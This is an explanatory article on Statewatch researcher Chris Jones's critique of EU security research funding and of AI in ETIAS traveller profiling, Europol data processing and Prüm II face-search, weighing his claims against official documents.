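# Chris Jones and Statewatch on AI in EU policing, borders and security

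## Who is Chris Jones, and what does he say about who funds security technology?

Chris Jones is a researcher at Statewatch, a civil liberties organisation in London. He studies how the European Union's police, border and migration authorities acquire data and technology, and much of his recent work concerns artificial intelligence. He criticises nearly everything he documents. He argues that public research funds help companies develop surveillance tools, that the agencies due to use those tools help choose the research topics, and that consultancies write the studies that officials use to justify the policy.

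Jones joined Statewatch in 2010, with a degree in history and a master's in human rights. Tony Bunyan, Statewatch's founder, handed the organisation over to him in September 2020. Jones stepped down as executive director in January 2026 and since February has worked only on research, according to his Statewatch staff page. Alamara Khwaja Bettum is now the director. Many older web pages still list Jones as executive director, including the page for Statewatch's 2025 webinar *Artificial intelligence, artificial security*. He usually writes with others. Romain Lanneau, a legal researcher, co-wrote *Automating Authority* (2025), the fullest statement of the case on AI, and Jane Kilpatrick co-wrote the report his figure for spending on AI at the border comes from.

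### How Statewatch works

Bunyan started Statewatch in 1991, and its early reporting followed the laws and institutions that came with the Maastricht Treaty, which created the EU. It is a registered charity funded by grants from trusts and by donations. Its stated mission is to "monitor, analyse and expose state activity that threatens civil liberties". This is advocacy, and the adjectives in its reports reflect that. The source documents are easier to judge, because Statewatch usually publishes them alongside the reports.

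Statewatch's staff file requests under the EU's access-to-documents rules. They also collect papers that circulate among national governments in the Council of the EU, some of them restricted or leaked, and compare all these documents with the wording of the law. This works well for establishing who proposed what and when, but less well where officials black out the files. *Building the infrastructure*, a chapter of Statewatch's *Automating Authority*, reproduces a police working group's agenda with a passage censored, and says the papers obtained cannot verify that group's claim to have changed the EU's AI Act.

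Planning also produces the most documents, and some of those plans fail. In 2022 the Commission, the EU's executive, offered to pay up to half of an €8 million project to build a shared pool of police data for training AI, but nobody applied. A smaller €1 million scheme started in March 2024. Jones and Lanneau acknowledge this limitation. They tell readers to expect no "smoking guns" and present abandoned plans as signs of where officials want to go. That is a fair use of such papers, as long as readers don't take a plan as evidence that a system is in operation.

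Four EU bodies recur in his work. eu-LISA runs the large shared databases for policing, borders and migration. Europol collects and analyses data to support national police forces. Frontex is the border and coast guard agency. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how all EU bodies handle personal data. In 2019, it objected to the EU asylum office collecting social media posts to forecast migration.

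Jones and Lanneau use the term "security AI" for AI in policing, border control, immigration, asylum and criminal justice. These systems use data to produce predictions, profiles or risk assessments, which can influence a visa decision or a criminal investigation. They define the term by purpose rather than technique, so it covers a chatbot for visa applicants as well as a face-matching system.

### From "NeoConOpticon" to "Market Forces"

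The argument about security funding predates Jones's time at Statewatch. Hayes (2006), in *Arming Big Brother*, described a "security-industrial complex" growing out of the military-industrial one as the boundaries between armies, security services and police broke down. Three years later, Statewatch and the Transnational Institute, a research institute in Amsterdam, published *NeoConOpticon*. It covered the first 85 projects of the European Security Research Programme, through which the EU pays for new policing, border and surveillance technology. According to the Transnational Institute's summary, the report found that Europe's largest defence and IT contractors were benefiting from a €1.4 billion fund.

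The programme's origins are the best evidence for this view. In 2003 the EU endorsed a "Group of Personalities" to plan research on homeland security. The Correspondent, a journalism site, reported that the group included senior figures from Thales, BAE Systems and EADS (now Airbus) and representatives of Siemens and Ericsson, but no scientists or civil society organisations. The group urged public research on technology for both battlefield and civilian use. The EU provided €65 million in 2004 and gave the programme its own place in the budget in 2007.

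Jones wrote *Market Forces*, which Statewatch again produced with the Transnational Institute, according to a press release dated 31 August 2017 (Statewatch 2017). He found that private companies received almost €552 million from the 2007–13 programme, about 40% of the total. Thales alone received €28.5 million across 63 projects. The chair of the Commission's advisory group on security research was a former senior employee of the arms firm Finmeccanica who had also chaired an industry lobby group. Jones was also struck that the Commission funded surveillance before the relevant laws existed. It began funding Eurosur, a border surveillance network, in 2007, six years before a law established it, and put €50 million into air passenger surveillance in 2012, four years before the legislation.

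Jones says EU security spending for 2014–20 came to "at least €8 billion", about double the figure for the previous seven years. He lists €3.8 billion for the Internal Security Fund, €1.7 billion for research, €2.4 billion for agencies and €3.1 billion for the asylum and migration fund. These amounts add up to €11 billion, and are close to his €8 billion total only if the asylum and migration fund is excluded.

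*Market Forces* also contains considerable evidence against a simple story of corporate capture. The largest recipient in 2007–13 was the Fraunhofer Institute, a German research organisation, with €51.5 million. The Commission sometimes turned down industry's proposals. In 2011 it suggested a softer, more social research agenda, but national officials and members of the European Parliament, some with close links to the industry, rejected the idea. The money also produced little hardware. Only 11% of projects in the first full programme reported registering any intellectual property, and Jones concluded that the programme had "the appearance of a €1.4 billion networking exercise". He thinks the network matters because it binds companies and officials to a shared idea of what security is. He may be right, but that is harder to demonstrate than a finished product would be.

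### The €341 million

The figure Statewatch most often uses for AI at the border comes from Kilpatrick and Jones (2022), *A clear and present danger*. They searched EU security research grants from 2007 to 2020 and found 51 projects on immigration and border control with "some element" of AI. The grants totalled just over €341 million, with €181 million under the first programme and €160 million under the second. Statewatch's *EU has spent over €340 million on border AI technology*, which announced the result, described the total as what the EU had spent on such research "since 2007".

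The €341 million figure is sound as a measure of research grants, but it leaves out purchases and stops in 2020. It also includes projects in which AI was only one part. ROBORDER, for example, received almost €8 million to try to build a border surveillance system out of unmanned robots, with radars and thermal cameras as well as software. Over fourteen years, €341 million is about €24 million a year, and roughly a ninth of the total security research budget for the period.

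Kilpatrick and Jones write that private companies received the "majority" of the money, but their table puts the companies' share at 48%, which is the largest share but less than half. They also point out that some of these companies are wholly or partly state-owned. The Spanish state owns Isdefe, second on their list of corporate recipients, and held almost 19% of Indra, the first. The largest single recipient was KEMEA, a security think-tank under a Greek ministry, which received nearly €11.4 million. On these figures, the "complex" looks like a partnership in which governments both provide and receive the money, and calling it "corporate" understates their role.

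*Europe's techno borders*, by EuroMed Rights and Statewatch, later counted more than €250 million for 49 border technology projects between 2014 and 2022. This figure overlaps with the earlier one and uses a different definition, so the two can't be added together.

### Frontex and the choice of research topics

*Automating Authority* pays more attention to the agencies than earlier work did. In 2019 Frontex gained the power to identify topics for the EU's security research programme. Statewatch says the agency is meant to propose topics, evaluate applications, oversee the winning projects, and then help authorities acquire and use the results. Recent subjects include maritime surveillance, detection of forged documents, and tools that gather online material on how people abroad see the EU and their chances of migrating there. Frontex also has its own money for research. Its 2024 grant budget,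 which covers research and other projects, was just over €7.4 million. In 2022 a new mandate barred Europol from taking part in the research projects and gave it a role in setting their priorities instead.

Jones and Lanneau call this a "structural, agenda-setting role". That seems right, though having a say over topics gives less power than having a say over which projects are funded. In a 2018 funding round, 230 applications sought €1.4 billion from a budget of €206 million, and a separate executive agency ranked them with the help of outside experts (European Commission, 2019). That round came before Frontex had its new role, so it cannot show how much weight Frontex's opinion carries now.

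One defence of the arrangement is that researchers who never talk to border guards tend to build things border guards do not want, as the early programme's poor results suggest. But the people the cameras will film do not propose research topics, and the ethics checks that might protect their interests seem weak. *No Access to Border Tech*, by the separate campaign group AlgorithmWatch, found that most projects pass those checks without a robust examination of possible harm to human rights. The Transnational Institute (2026) has since traced Frontex's grants and contracts to universities.

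### Deloitte and the "centre of excellence"

The argument about consultancies rests heavily on one episode at eu-LISA. In October 2021 the agency's staff drafted a roadmap of ten AI initiatives, which its management board never adopted. The top initiative was a "centre of excellence" to coordinate AI work across EU policing, border control and justice. The drafters credited the Commission with the idea, but they cited a report by the consultancy Deloitte, which carried a legal notice in which the Commission disclaimed responsibility for any use of the contents.

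The Commission's home affairs department then obtained a second, more detailed study, also from Deloitte. The consultants held three workshops with officials from eu-LISA and the Commission and wrote a strategy, an operating model and a list of technical requirements. The centre was to grow out of a practical first project, a chatbot for visa applicants. Statewatch found the study among that project's papers through an access request. The plan then lapsed. A working group meant to be the first step met six times and stopped 15 months into its three-year mandate. eu-LISA's press office told Statewatch that the agency would act if national authorities and the Commission considered such a centre necessary.

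The papers establish that a very far-reaching plan went from a consultant's report to an agency's roadmap without democratic debate, but not that Deloitte steered anybody. Its first report drew on interviews with EU officials, and the firm may simply have written down what those officials already wanted. Jones and Lanneau believe this of most such studies, which they say lend a "veneer of independence and impartiality" to proposals that are more or less settled. But officials using consultants as cover is a different problem from consultants leading officials, and *Automating Authority* does not consistently separate the two. The eu-LISA documents fit the first problem better.

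Deloitte also produced, with another consultancy, Ecorys, the study of the EU security market that the European Commission (2022) published. It later worked on the European Commission's *Study on strengthening EU-funded security research and innovation* (2025), a review of twenty years of the research programme.

### The Commission's case, and the next budget

In *Innovation and security research*, the European Commission defends the programme by arguing that Europe's security market is fragmented, that inventions stay in the laboratory unless industry takes part, and that the EU should not depend on outsiders for critical technology. It puts the €1.7 billion for 2014–20 at about half of all public money for civil security research in the EU. A staff paper from the European Commission (2021) named biometrics and AI as sensitive areas where research supports that independence. Projects must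 respect privacy and other fundamental rights, and applicants go through ethics screening and fill in a table on their project's effects on society.

SwissCore's *Fostering an EU security research ecosystem* reports the 2025 review's main findings as about €33.3 billion in output, a return of 7.3 on the investment, and some 200,000 jobs between 2015 and 2020. These figures measure economic activity, not whether the tools made anyone safer or how much they harmed the people under surveillance. The review also reported that multinationals and repeat participants were over-represented and that too few results reached the market. Jones had complained of both problems in 2017.

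When Statewatch wrote about the small circle of firms that maintain the EU's databases, a representative of the French biometrics firm Idemia replied, in Biometric Update's *Datafication of EU borders and ballooning private sector spending*, that the company had won its contract through a competitive tender under EU rules. Jones's complaint is mostly about who decides what the EU should buy, a decision made before any tender.

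Civil security has €1.4 billion in the EU's 2021–27 research programme, less than in the period before. Research projects still have contact with officials. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Projects to Policy Seminar* (2026) brought almost 40 new projects together with officials from six Commission departments and four EU agencies. But the growth and the large sums are now in the funds and agencies that could buy and use the results. In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) proposed €81 billion for migration, borders and internal security in 2028–34, tripling the main funds. Frontex would get €11.9 billion, Europol €3 billion and border management a further €15.4 billion. Defence would get far more. In its *EU Military Spending Factsheet 2* (2026), the Dutch anti-arms-trade group Stop Wapenhandel counts €125.2 billion proposed for a budget window covering security, the defence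 industry and space.

Jones expects the next budget to "fund more death at Europe's borders", as he put it in Statewatch's *Next EU budget seen as funding migration crackdown*, and to bring more state surveillance. The Commission's breakdown has no separate line for AI, so it is unclear from the breakdown how much of the money would go to the systems he writes about. The €81 billion is also only an initial proposal, which could change in negotiations. A compromise text that António Costa, president of the European Council, put to governments in November 2026 would cut the Commission's overall budget proposal by 10%, according to The New Union Post's *Costa's 2028-2034 MFF nego box further cuts Global Europe* (2026).

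## How do EU databases profile travellers, and why does he object?

Citizens of 105 countries, some five billion people, need a visa to visit the Schengen area, the European countries without routine checks at their shared borders. Another 1.4 billion people, from around 60 countries, can visit without a visa, but the EU plans to make them apply online for permission before they travel. In *Automated Suspicion*, Jones (2020), with research help from Yurema Pallarés Pla, followed both kinds of traveller and their data from application to departure. He concluded that the EU was placing all of them under a "veil of suspicion", and thought automated profiling was perhaps the most troubling part.

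### The databases and what links them

The Visa Information System (VIS) stores short-stay visa applications and held 42 million sets of fingerprints at the end of 2018. The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will hold applications from visitors who need no visa. The Entry/Exit System (EES) records when short-stay visitors cross the border and identifies those who overstay. Eurodac stores asylum seekers' fingerprints. The Schengen Information System (SIS) contains police and border alerts, such as entry bans. ECRIS-TCN covers non-EU citizens convicted of crimes in the EU.

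The EU used to keep such databases apart. Its interoperability project lets authorities search them together and match the records. One component, the Common Identity Repository, copies names, dates of birth, passport details, fingerprints and photographs from every database except SIS into a single store, with an initial capacity of 300 million records. Another, the Multiple Identity Detector, compares each new file with the existing ones. If it finds a match, it creates a "yellow link", and an official has to decide whether the records belong to one person who has, say, changed their name, one person using a false identity, or two people with similar details.

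The shared biometric matching system compares faces and fingerprints. Jones and Lanneau found a description of it in eu-LISA's 2021 AI roadmap. Neural networks turn each image into a template, a mathematical representation that the system can store and compare with others. They also help extract usable templates from poor images. When the system checks whether two images show the same person, AI builds the templates but does not compare them. These databases and their components are exempt from the AI Act until the end of 2030.

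Officials can search the EU databases, Europol's data and Interpol's files with one query through the European search portal, within the limits of their access rights. A separate store, the Central Repository for Reporting and Statistics, draws on the EU databases and supplies figures for profiling travellers.

### One application, step by step

Suppose a British teacher wants to spend a week in Spain once ETIAS is running. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) requires her to fill in an online form with her name, her parents' first names, her date and place of birth, nationality, address, level of education, type of job and first destination. She must also disclose certain criminal convictions from the past ten years (twenty for terrorism), any stay in a war zone and any order to leave a country. The system records her IP address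 too. She gives no fingerprints on the form because border guards will take four, along with a photograph, for the EES. The 2018 law set the fee at €7, and it is now €20, according to Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*.

The central system compares the traveller's answers with the EU databases, Europol's data and two Interpol databases, one of which lists lost and stolen passports. It looks for records such as an entry ban, a refused visa or an earlier overstay. It also checks a new watchlist, where Europol and national authorities list people they suspect of terrorism or serious crime, or have "reasonable grounds" to believe will commit such crimes.

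The screening rules then compare the form with risk indicators, which are combinations of traits. The regulation defines these rules as "an algorithm enabling profiling". For ETIAS, the permitted traits are age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, level of education and type of job. The visa version leaves out education and adds the countries of destination, the country of first entry and the purpose of travel. Comparing a form with a fixed list doesn't require machine learning. Officials are more likely to use AI when deciding which combinations to put on the list.

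If nothing matches, the system approves the teacher automatically, usually within minutes, and the authorisation lasts three years. If something matches, staff at the ETIAS Central Unit, which is part of Frontex, have 12 hours to check whether the match is genuine. Genuine and doubtful matches go to a national office. An official there must refuse her if SIS contains an entry ban against her or lists her passport as lost or stolen. In most other cases the official weighs the risk and decides, but can never base the decision on a risk indicator alone. Another member state can veto the application if its data caused the match, while Europol can only give an opinion. An official who has doubts but too little evidence to refuse can approve the trip and add a flag recommending a closer check at the border.

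EU lawmakers expected "the vast majority" of applications to be processed automatically and fewer than 0.1% of applicants to be interviewed, but the share that would go to human review is unclear. Jones cites an expectation that the EES would hold files on almost 50 million visa-free travellers by 2025. If that many people applied, fewer than 50,000 would be interviewed, and each percentage point sent to human review would add up to almost 500,000 people. These are not yearly figures, since nobody has to apply every year.

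### How past refusals feed back into the profile

The Commission has to define the risks partly from statistics. These include abnormal rates of overstaying or refusal at the border for a "specific group of travellers", abnormal rates of refused ETIAS applications, and correlations between answers on the application form and later overstays or refusals. National governments and health bodies also contribute evidence. The Commission reviews the specific risks at least every six months, and the Central Unit turns them into combinations of traits.

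Refusals are officials' decisions, unlike overstays, which are travellers' actions as recorded by the EES, and using refusals as evidence of risk is circular. ETIAS approves everyone without a match, so nearly all refusals will come from people the system has already singled out. If an indicator picks out young men from a certain city, officials will examine them and refuse some, and those refusals will then count as evidence that the group is risky. Officials cannot examine a random sample of other applicants for comparison, because the regulation requires automatic approval for them. The Central Unit must evaluate its indicators before and after use, and to do that well it will have to rely mainly on overstay records.

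Jones also argued that if visa data reflect member states' interests, so will the "risks" that the system finds in them. He cited a 2013 study that found very high refusal rates for citizens of sub-Saharan African states, and patterns in countries such as France and the Netherlands that followed colonial history and economic interest. Member states can also demand a say, and a veto, over visas for particular nationalities. In 2020 the list of those nationalities covered 38 countries, more than a third of those whose citizens need a visa.

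### The 2022 study of AI profiling

In November 2022 the contractors Unisys and Wavestone finished a study for Frontex and eu-LISA on using AI with the statistics store. Jones and Lanneau describe seven proposed uses. AI would find groups of risky travellers in past data, look for deviations from known risk profiles, and analyse correlations between profiles. It would search text for keywords that might point to a risk, suggest when officials should revise an indicator, and estimate whether a new profile was likely to produce matches. The seventh use was a chatbot for applicants and officials.

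In the most far-reaching proposal, the contractors suggested defining "normal" behaviour and marking departures from it as "suspicious". But the regulation requires each indicator to rest on a specific, previously identified risk, and being unusual is not such a risk. The study also treated the statistics store as only one of the sources the AI might use. Jones and Lanneau think this would go beyond the current law, and they seem to be right, at least for ETIAS.

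The contractors described the study as research only and cautioned that the agencies might not use AI in the ways it suggested, so it is weak evidence of what ETIAS will do. The study is also inconsistent, because it states that the technology should "not be used to predict or forecast the future", yet the design has a "predictive analytics" function and a component called "Produce Predictions". Some of this may be a matter of vocabulary, since engineers call almost any output of a trained model a prediction, including a label on an old record. But the disclaimer would be hard to follow whatever the component is called, since an indicator that flags people because others like them overstayed is a forecast about those people.

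### Suspicion without individual grounds

Jones objects to screening people whom nobody has reason to suspect. The Commission argued in a 2016 paper that border guards had no information about visa-free travellers before they arrived. EU lawmakers added that advance screening would reduce the number of people turned away at the border. That would help travellers who would otherwise pay for a flight and be sent home. The United States, Canada and Australia run similar schemes.

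These are good reasons for checking names against entry bans, but weaker ones for profiling everyone else. Jones quotes Susie Alegre and colleagues, who argued in a 2017 study for the European Parliament that the EU was adding profiling because it would have enough data to do it, not because of a clear need.

He also says that no EU institution has publicly explained why the watchlist is necessary, given that SIS and Europol's files can already hold suspects. The EU regulation sets some limits by requiring authorities to judge that an entry is accurate and important enough, review it at least once a year, and use a SIS alert instead wherever the conditions for one are met. This last rule prevents duplication, but it also means that the watchlist will tend to hold people on whom the authorities have too little for an alert, which rather supports Jones's concern.

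### Discrimination by proxy

The regulation bans indicators based on information revealing race, ethnic or social origin, religion and several other characteristics, and no indicator may be based solely on age or sex. But the permitted traits include nationality and city of residence, which together can indicate ethnicity fairly well, and education and job type, which reveal a good deal about social origin. The regulation's general list of forbidden grounds for discrimination also omits nationality.

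A Fundamental Rights Guidance Board, which includes the EDPS and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, will examine the indicators and publish a yearly report. The board can see the files but cannot block an indicator. In 2017 the Fundamental Rights Agency warned that there was little research on whether risk indicators could work without discriminatory profiling, and wanted a test phase first. Jones complains that the EU showed "no such caution". This is his strongest objection, because the EU has built the system around traits that can serve as proxies, and the safeguards depend on people noticing them afterwards.

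### Errors that spread

The Fundamental Rights Agency found in 2018 that some VIS files had the wrong person's fingerprints attached, which caused false matches, and that "significant amounts" of other data were inaccurate. Linking databases lets a mistake in one affect decisions made with another. The interoperability laws require automated quality checks, and in ETIAS two sets of officials look at a match before anyone refuses an application. They can also note that an earlier match was false, so the traveller doesn't have the same trouble at the border. Human review should catch many mix-ups between two people, but it is less likely to catch a false record about the right person.

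Jones's example of this is Interpol's database of lost and stolen passports, which governments have used against their opponents. In 2017 the journalist Sevgi Akarçesme was removed from a flight from Brussels to New York after Turkey falsely reported her passport as lost or stolen. Jones is wrong to say that ETIAS will automatically refuse anyone whose passport is in that database. Refusal is compulsory only when the report is in SIS, the EU's own system. After an Interpol match, a national official has to assess the case. The official may still believe Interpol over the traveller, as Jones fears, but the law doesn't require it.

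### Data collected for one purpose and used for another

Data protection law generally requires authorities to collect personal data for a stated purpose and not to use it for an incompatible one. The Common Identity Repository lets police check identities against details that people gave in order to travel. In 2010 the Commission itself wrote that a single system with multiple purposes would be "a gross and illegitimate restriction" of privacy. The EU answers that the databases remain distinct and that officials see only what their access rights allow. Jones replies that the rules for identity checks are loose, because doubts about a person's identity can be enough to justify a check and national law governs most of the rest. He expects more checks on people who look foreign.

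Jones argues that the law fails to meet EU standards on police access, partly because nobody has shown that non-EU citizens are more of a security threat than EU citizens, whose data the repository leaves out. He takes this argument from a November 2019 report on what interoperability means for people with irregular status, by Statewatch and PICUM, a network that defends undocumented migrants' rights.

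EU law now routinely gives police access to migration databases. The Commission at first saw too little evidence to justify police access to the EES, but member states overruled it, and the Commission's ETIAS proposal included access from the start. Police have made modest use of this access. Their searches of VIS rose from 500 in 2013 to over 2,500 in 2017, and they searched Eurodac only 449 times in 2019. Jones takes the Eurodac figure as a sign that the need was never urgent, but it is also a sign that police were not trawling the database on a large scale.

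### Weak remedies

A person refused by ETIAS can appeal, and must be told how in an official language of their country. The appeal takes place in the country that refused them, under its national law. Few people will appeal over a week's holiday because, as Jones points out, most will be fighting an unfamiliar legal system in a foreign language.

The refusal notice must give a ground from a fixed list, such as posing a "security risk", but need not identify the indicator or the traits behind it. Officials must record their reasons in the file, where a court can examine them. The flag for a closer border check is harder to challenge because only border authorities can see it. Jones draws a comparison with the case of Eyal Weizman, a researcher on state violence whom the United States barred in 2020 after an algorithm identified him as a security risk. Officials gave Weizman no reason and asked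 him which of his contacts might have triggered the algorithm.

### What is running in late 2026

The EES is the main part in use. It began on 12 October 2025 and was due to be fully operational from 10 April 2026, according to EIG Law's *EU Entry/Exit System Goes Live on April 10, 2026*. Corry (2026) reported in *NINE EU member states quietly given extra time* that a grace period ended on 6 September, but nine countries got more time before full enforcement. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1155* (2026) set 12 June 2026 as the start date for the search portal. ETIAS is not running. The European Commission had planned to launch it in the last quarter of 2026 but postponed it again, and had not confirmed a date by mid-October, according to Corry (2026) in *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites*.

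In 2020 Jones repeated the official plan for the EES to start at the end of 2021, but it started nearly four years later. He also expected visa applications to go fully digital and all the data in them to enter VIS. The EU approved digital applications in November 2023, but the newly digitised data stay with the country handling the application. Jones and Lanneau suspect this will change.

Official plans give some support to his warning that profiling would spread. Statewatch's *EU: Police plans for the "future of travel"* reports that a group set up by Europol and Frontex in 2019 proposed a wider "European System for Traveller Screening", which would probably use AI. The group called ETIAS and the VIS reform "an interesting test case". It has since dissolved, and its proposal would need new laws.

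Jones's central prediction, that the indicators will discriminate, cannot be tested until ETIAS starts. The Central Unit will then have to publish yearly figures on automatic approvals, manual reviews by each member state, and refusals broken down by applicants' country and the ground for refusal. It will not have to publish how often each risk indicator led to a refusal.

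## What does he say about AI at Europol, Frontex and national police forces?

ETIAS began with a public law, but Jones and Lanneau write that Europol first held more data than its rules allowed, and that lawmakers then changed the rules.

### The "big data challenge"

Under the rules in force in 2019, Europol could process personal data only on certain categories of people, such as suspects, victims and witnesses, and could keep much more about suspects than about anyone else. But national police forces were sending it huge unsorted datasets. After the terrorist attacks in Paris and Brussels, it received more than 16.7 terabytes. Europol couldn't tell which people in such a dataset were suspects without analysing it, and analysing it meant processing data on people outside the permitted categories.

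In April 2019, Catherine De Bolle, who had run Europol for less than a year, reported "major compliance issues" to the EDPS. The EDPS investigated and warned that people risked being wrongly linked to crime across the EU, which could affect their jobs and their freedom to travel. It admonished Europol in September 2020. Europol took some measures but still set no proper limit on how long it kept unsorted data, so on 3 January 2022 the EDPS ordered it to delete data on people with no established link to crime.

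Less than six months later, on 28 June 2022, a new Europol regulation took effect. Wahl (2023) explains in *General Court* that two of its provisions allowed member states to retroactively authorise Europol to process large datasets they had already sent. The processing had to support an ongoing criminal investigation. Jones and Lanneau say that the European Parliament and the Council changed the law to legalise what Europol was doing instead of making it comply. They are right about the effect, although the Commission had proposed the reform in December 2020, more than a year before the deletion order.

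The EDPS sued the Parliament and the Council on 16 September 2022, according to eucrim's *Spotlight EDPS Action for Annulment against Parts of New Europol Regulation*. It argued that the provisions infringed its independence and in effect annulled its order, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (2023). The EU's General Court dismissed the case in September 2023 because it found that the provisions did not directly concern the EDPS, so it never decided whether they were lawful.

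The EDPS appealed. In May 2025 an Advocate General, whose advice does not bind the Court of Justice, backed the EDPS's right to sue, according to Riehle in *AG*. It is unclear whether the court has ruled since. A win on this point would establish only that the EDPS may bring the case.

### Machine learning and facial recognition

By May 2021 Europol was using six types of AI, including facial recognition, automatic translation and a tool for analysing malware. One Europol official has described models that tag millions of pictures, pull names and bank accounts out of text, and search for photographs of cocaine bricks with a particular logo. These tools mostly sort material for a human analyst.

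In October 2020 Europol consulted the EDPS about a more sensitive use of AI, in which machine learning would pick out the messages and users for investigators to look at first. Jones and Lanneau think the messages probably came from EncroChat or Sky ECC, two encrypted communications services that police had broken into. Police reportedly obtained around a billion messages from Sky ECC alone, far more than any team could read.

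The EDPS had been asking Europol about machine learning since May 2019 and considered its answers unsatisfactory. In a March 2021 opinion, it called the agency's explanation of the new plan "often incomplete" and complained that it did not describe the processing itself. The EDPS had too little information to check whether the models were biased or the plan unlawful, so it made no finding on either. Leaving the EDPS without that information is arguably a more basic failing on Europol's part than bias or unlawfulness would have been.

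Europol's management board adopted a machine learning policy that June. The policy requires staff to consider necessity, accuracy, bias and human intervention, and lists some unacceptable uses. It does not cover predictive policing, automated decisions or research projects. Europol released it only after Statewatch asked for it, and blacked out large parts.

Europol consulted the EDPS again in October 2023, this time about a facial recognition system based on NeoFace Watch, made by the technology company NEC. NEC advertises that the software can match thousands of faces a minute in live video. Europol uses the system only on images and recordings that others send to it, and did not buy the optional machine learning component, so the purchase is not evidence that Europol scans crowds.

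The agency had three uses in mind: analysing particular investigations, checking new faces against its existing files, and working out whether incoming data was relevant to its work. It had assessed the data protection risks of only the first. The EDPS told it to assess the other two, specify whose faces it would search for, and run a pilot project. The EDPS also wanted to know how accurate the system was for children under 12.

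Europol mentioned in its papers the possibility of searching outside systems, such as those run by eu-LISA. The EDPS noted that this would considerably increase the impact on people's rights but did not investigate further. Neither body has made public whether Europol followed the advice it did get.

### Testing on live personal data

Europol also wants to build its own tools. An internal document from February 2023, which Statewatch obtained, lists almost three dozen technologies of interest, including voiceprint analysis, accent recognition and software that estimates a speaker's age and gender. Europol has planned to test them in a "sandbox", an isolated computing environment called ODIN (Operational Data for Innovation). A basic version would contain no personal data, but in a separate one staff could try a new tool on "a live, operational dataset containing personal data", meaning data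 from real police work.

Testing on real data is useful because a tool that works on clean practice material can fail on blurred photographs and bad phone lines, and it is better to find that out before an investigator relies on it. But isolating the software only stops it from affecting other systems. Police collected the data for a criminal case, and the people in it, who may include victims and witnesses, have no say in whether it is used for testing.

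The EDPS seems to have had trouble following this work too. It met Europol officials in January 2024, and they promised to send their data protection policies and information on planned projects. Nothing had arrived eight months later, so on 1 October the EDPS wrote to ask, among other things, whether the research had already started.

### The June 2026 proposal

On 24 June 2026 the Commission proposed to replace the Europol regulation. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would turn the exception that lawmakers made in 2022 into normal practice. Europol could process data on people outside the set categories whenever this was necessary and proportionate for its tasks. It would have to distinguish between suspects, witnesses and others only "where applicable and as far as possible". It would also have to keep the uncategorised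 data separate, inform its own data protection officer and delete the data once they had served their purpose.

The proposal would also give Europol a legal basis to develop, test and host AI systems for police forces, and would let it take part in research projects again, which the 2022 law had stopped it from doing. Research projects using personal data would need prior authorisation and an isolated environment. In urgent cases, Europol could begin certain kinds of processing before the EDPS had given its view, as long as it notified the EDPS first and consulted it afterwards. Europol would gain no coercive powers, so it still could not arrest anyone.

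The Commission estimates the additional cost to the EU at €1.053 billion, and the cost to national governments at about €590 million over seven years. Critics often cite €3 billion, which matches the total the Commission wants Europol to receive in 2028–34.

Statewatch's response came from Lanneau, who argues in *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026) that Europol could go "fishing for data" on people unconnected to any investigation and decide afterwards whether the data were useful. The Protect Not Surveil coalition goes further in *Proposed Europol reform dangerously erodes privacy, automates surveillance, and sidelines oversight* (2026), published on the website of EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The coalition says Europol could process personal data "indiscriminately" and could go ahead if the EDPS failed to give an opinion within two months.

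"Indiscriminately" is too strong for a text that requires necessity and proportionality. But Europol's tasks are broad, and its staff would be the first to judge what those tasks require. Wannes Bellaert, a researcher at Ghent University, objects in *With greater power comes no extra accountability* that the Commission is adding powers without closing the existing gaps in accountability.

The Commission's account of how it prepared the proposal supports the critics' case better than most of their own arguments do. The impact assessment left out "capability and technology development" because these areas already had broad support. The proposal has a chapter on technology, including AI, but the Commission did not assess the chapter's alternatives or effects on rights in the way it did for the data-sharing plans. Jones and Lanneau had complained a year earlier that officials were making such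 plans without democratic debate.

In May 2026 former Europol officials told journalists that the agency had run "shadow" systems outside the normal safeguards. Computer Weekly, whose reporters worked on the investigation, says in *EU proposes tech-backed expansion of Europol policing agency* that one network held petabytes of crime-related data and operated for years without scrutiny from regulators. Europol rejects the allegations and says it itself approached the EDPS about the systems. *Europol Faces Renewed Scrutiny Over Data Protection Failures* (Oren, 2026) reports that the EDPS has opened a fact-finding inquiry, which has not established any new violation.

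The proposal may still be narrowed. According to the European Parliament's *New Europol Regulation*, the Parliament and the Council decide on it as equals. National governments have cut back the Commission's plans before. Statewatch (2025) reported that in an earlier reform, the Council refused to let Europol use even non-coercive investigative measures.

### The case for police AI

The Commission argues that criminal networks work across borders and use encrypted messages and cryptocurrencies, while each national force sees only part of what they do. In its view, Europol can combine this information, but only if it can process very large datasets quickly. The Commission also reports that the powers granted in 2022 have strengthened investigations "without evidence of negative impacts on fundamental rights". This is weak reassurance, because the regulator who would look for such evidence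 has often lacked the information to do so.

Jones and Lanneau quote a Europol official who says AI can make policing "more efficient and effective", and concede that this "may well be true". But they doubt whether more efficient policing is desirable when the underlying problem is social or political. They give the example of migrant smuggling, arguing that a decade of enforcement has done little to reduce irregular migration and has pushed people onto more dangerous routes. Greece and Italy, above all, have imprisoned thousands of people who did nothing more than drive a boat.

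The example suits their argument well, but others would not. Some users of the hacked phone services were organising drug shipments and killings, and few people think the police should play a smaller part in dealing with such crimes. In those cases, the questions about Europol's AI are narrower ones about whether the tools work and what happens to everyone else in the dataset.

### Prüm II and protesters' records

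The report contains less about AI in national police forces, and much of that concerns intentions. German authorities are interested in "biometrics and face recognition", and the Czech Republic is aiming for "prediction of crime". Sweden has tested facial recognition at some borders.

Jones has written more about how national forces share data. The Prüm II regulation requires every EU country to let the others search its police databases of facial images, and to create such a database if it has none. Earlier rules already covered fingerprints, DNA and vehicle registrations. In an interview with CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups, published as *Interconnected police records facilitate cross-border access to information on protesters and activists*, Jones says the regulation passed in November 2023. Negotiators agreed the text that month, but the EU did not adopt it until 2024.

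Suppose French police have a photograph of an unknown robbery suspect. They send it to a central router, which passes the query to police databases in other countries. Software there compares the face with stored images and returns the closest candidates. The other country sends the person's details only after French officers have reviewed the candidates and confirmed a match. The system searches pictures that police already hold, not faces in the street. Jones worries that a force could one day connect its cameras to the new databases, but he acknowledges there is "no indication" of anyone doing so.

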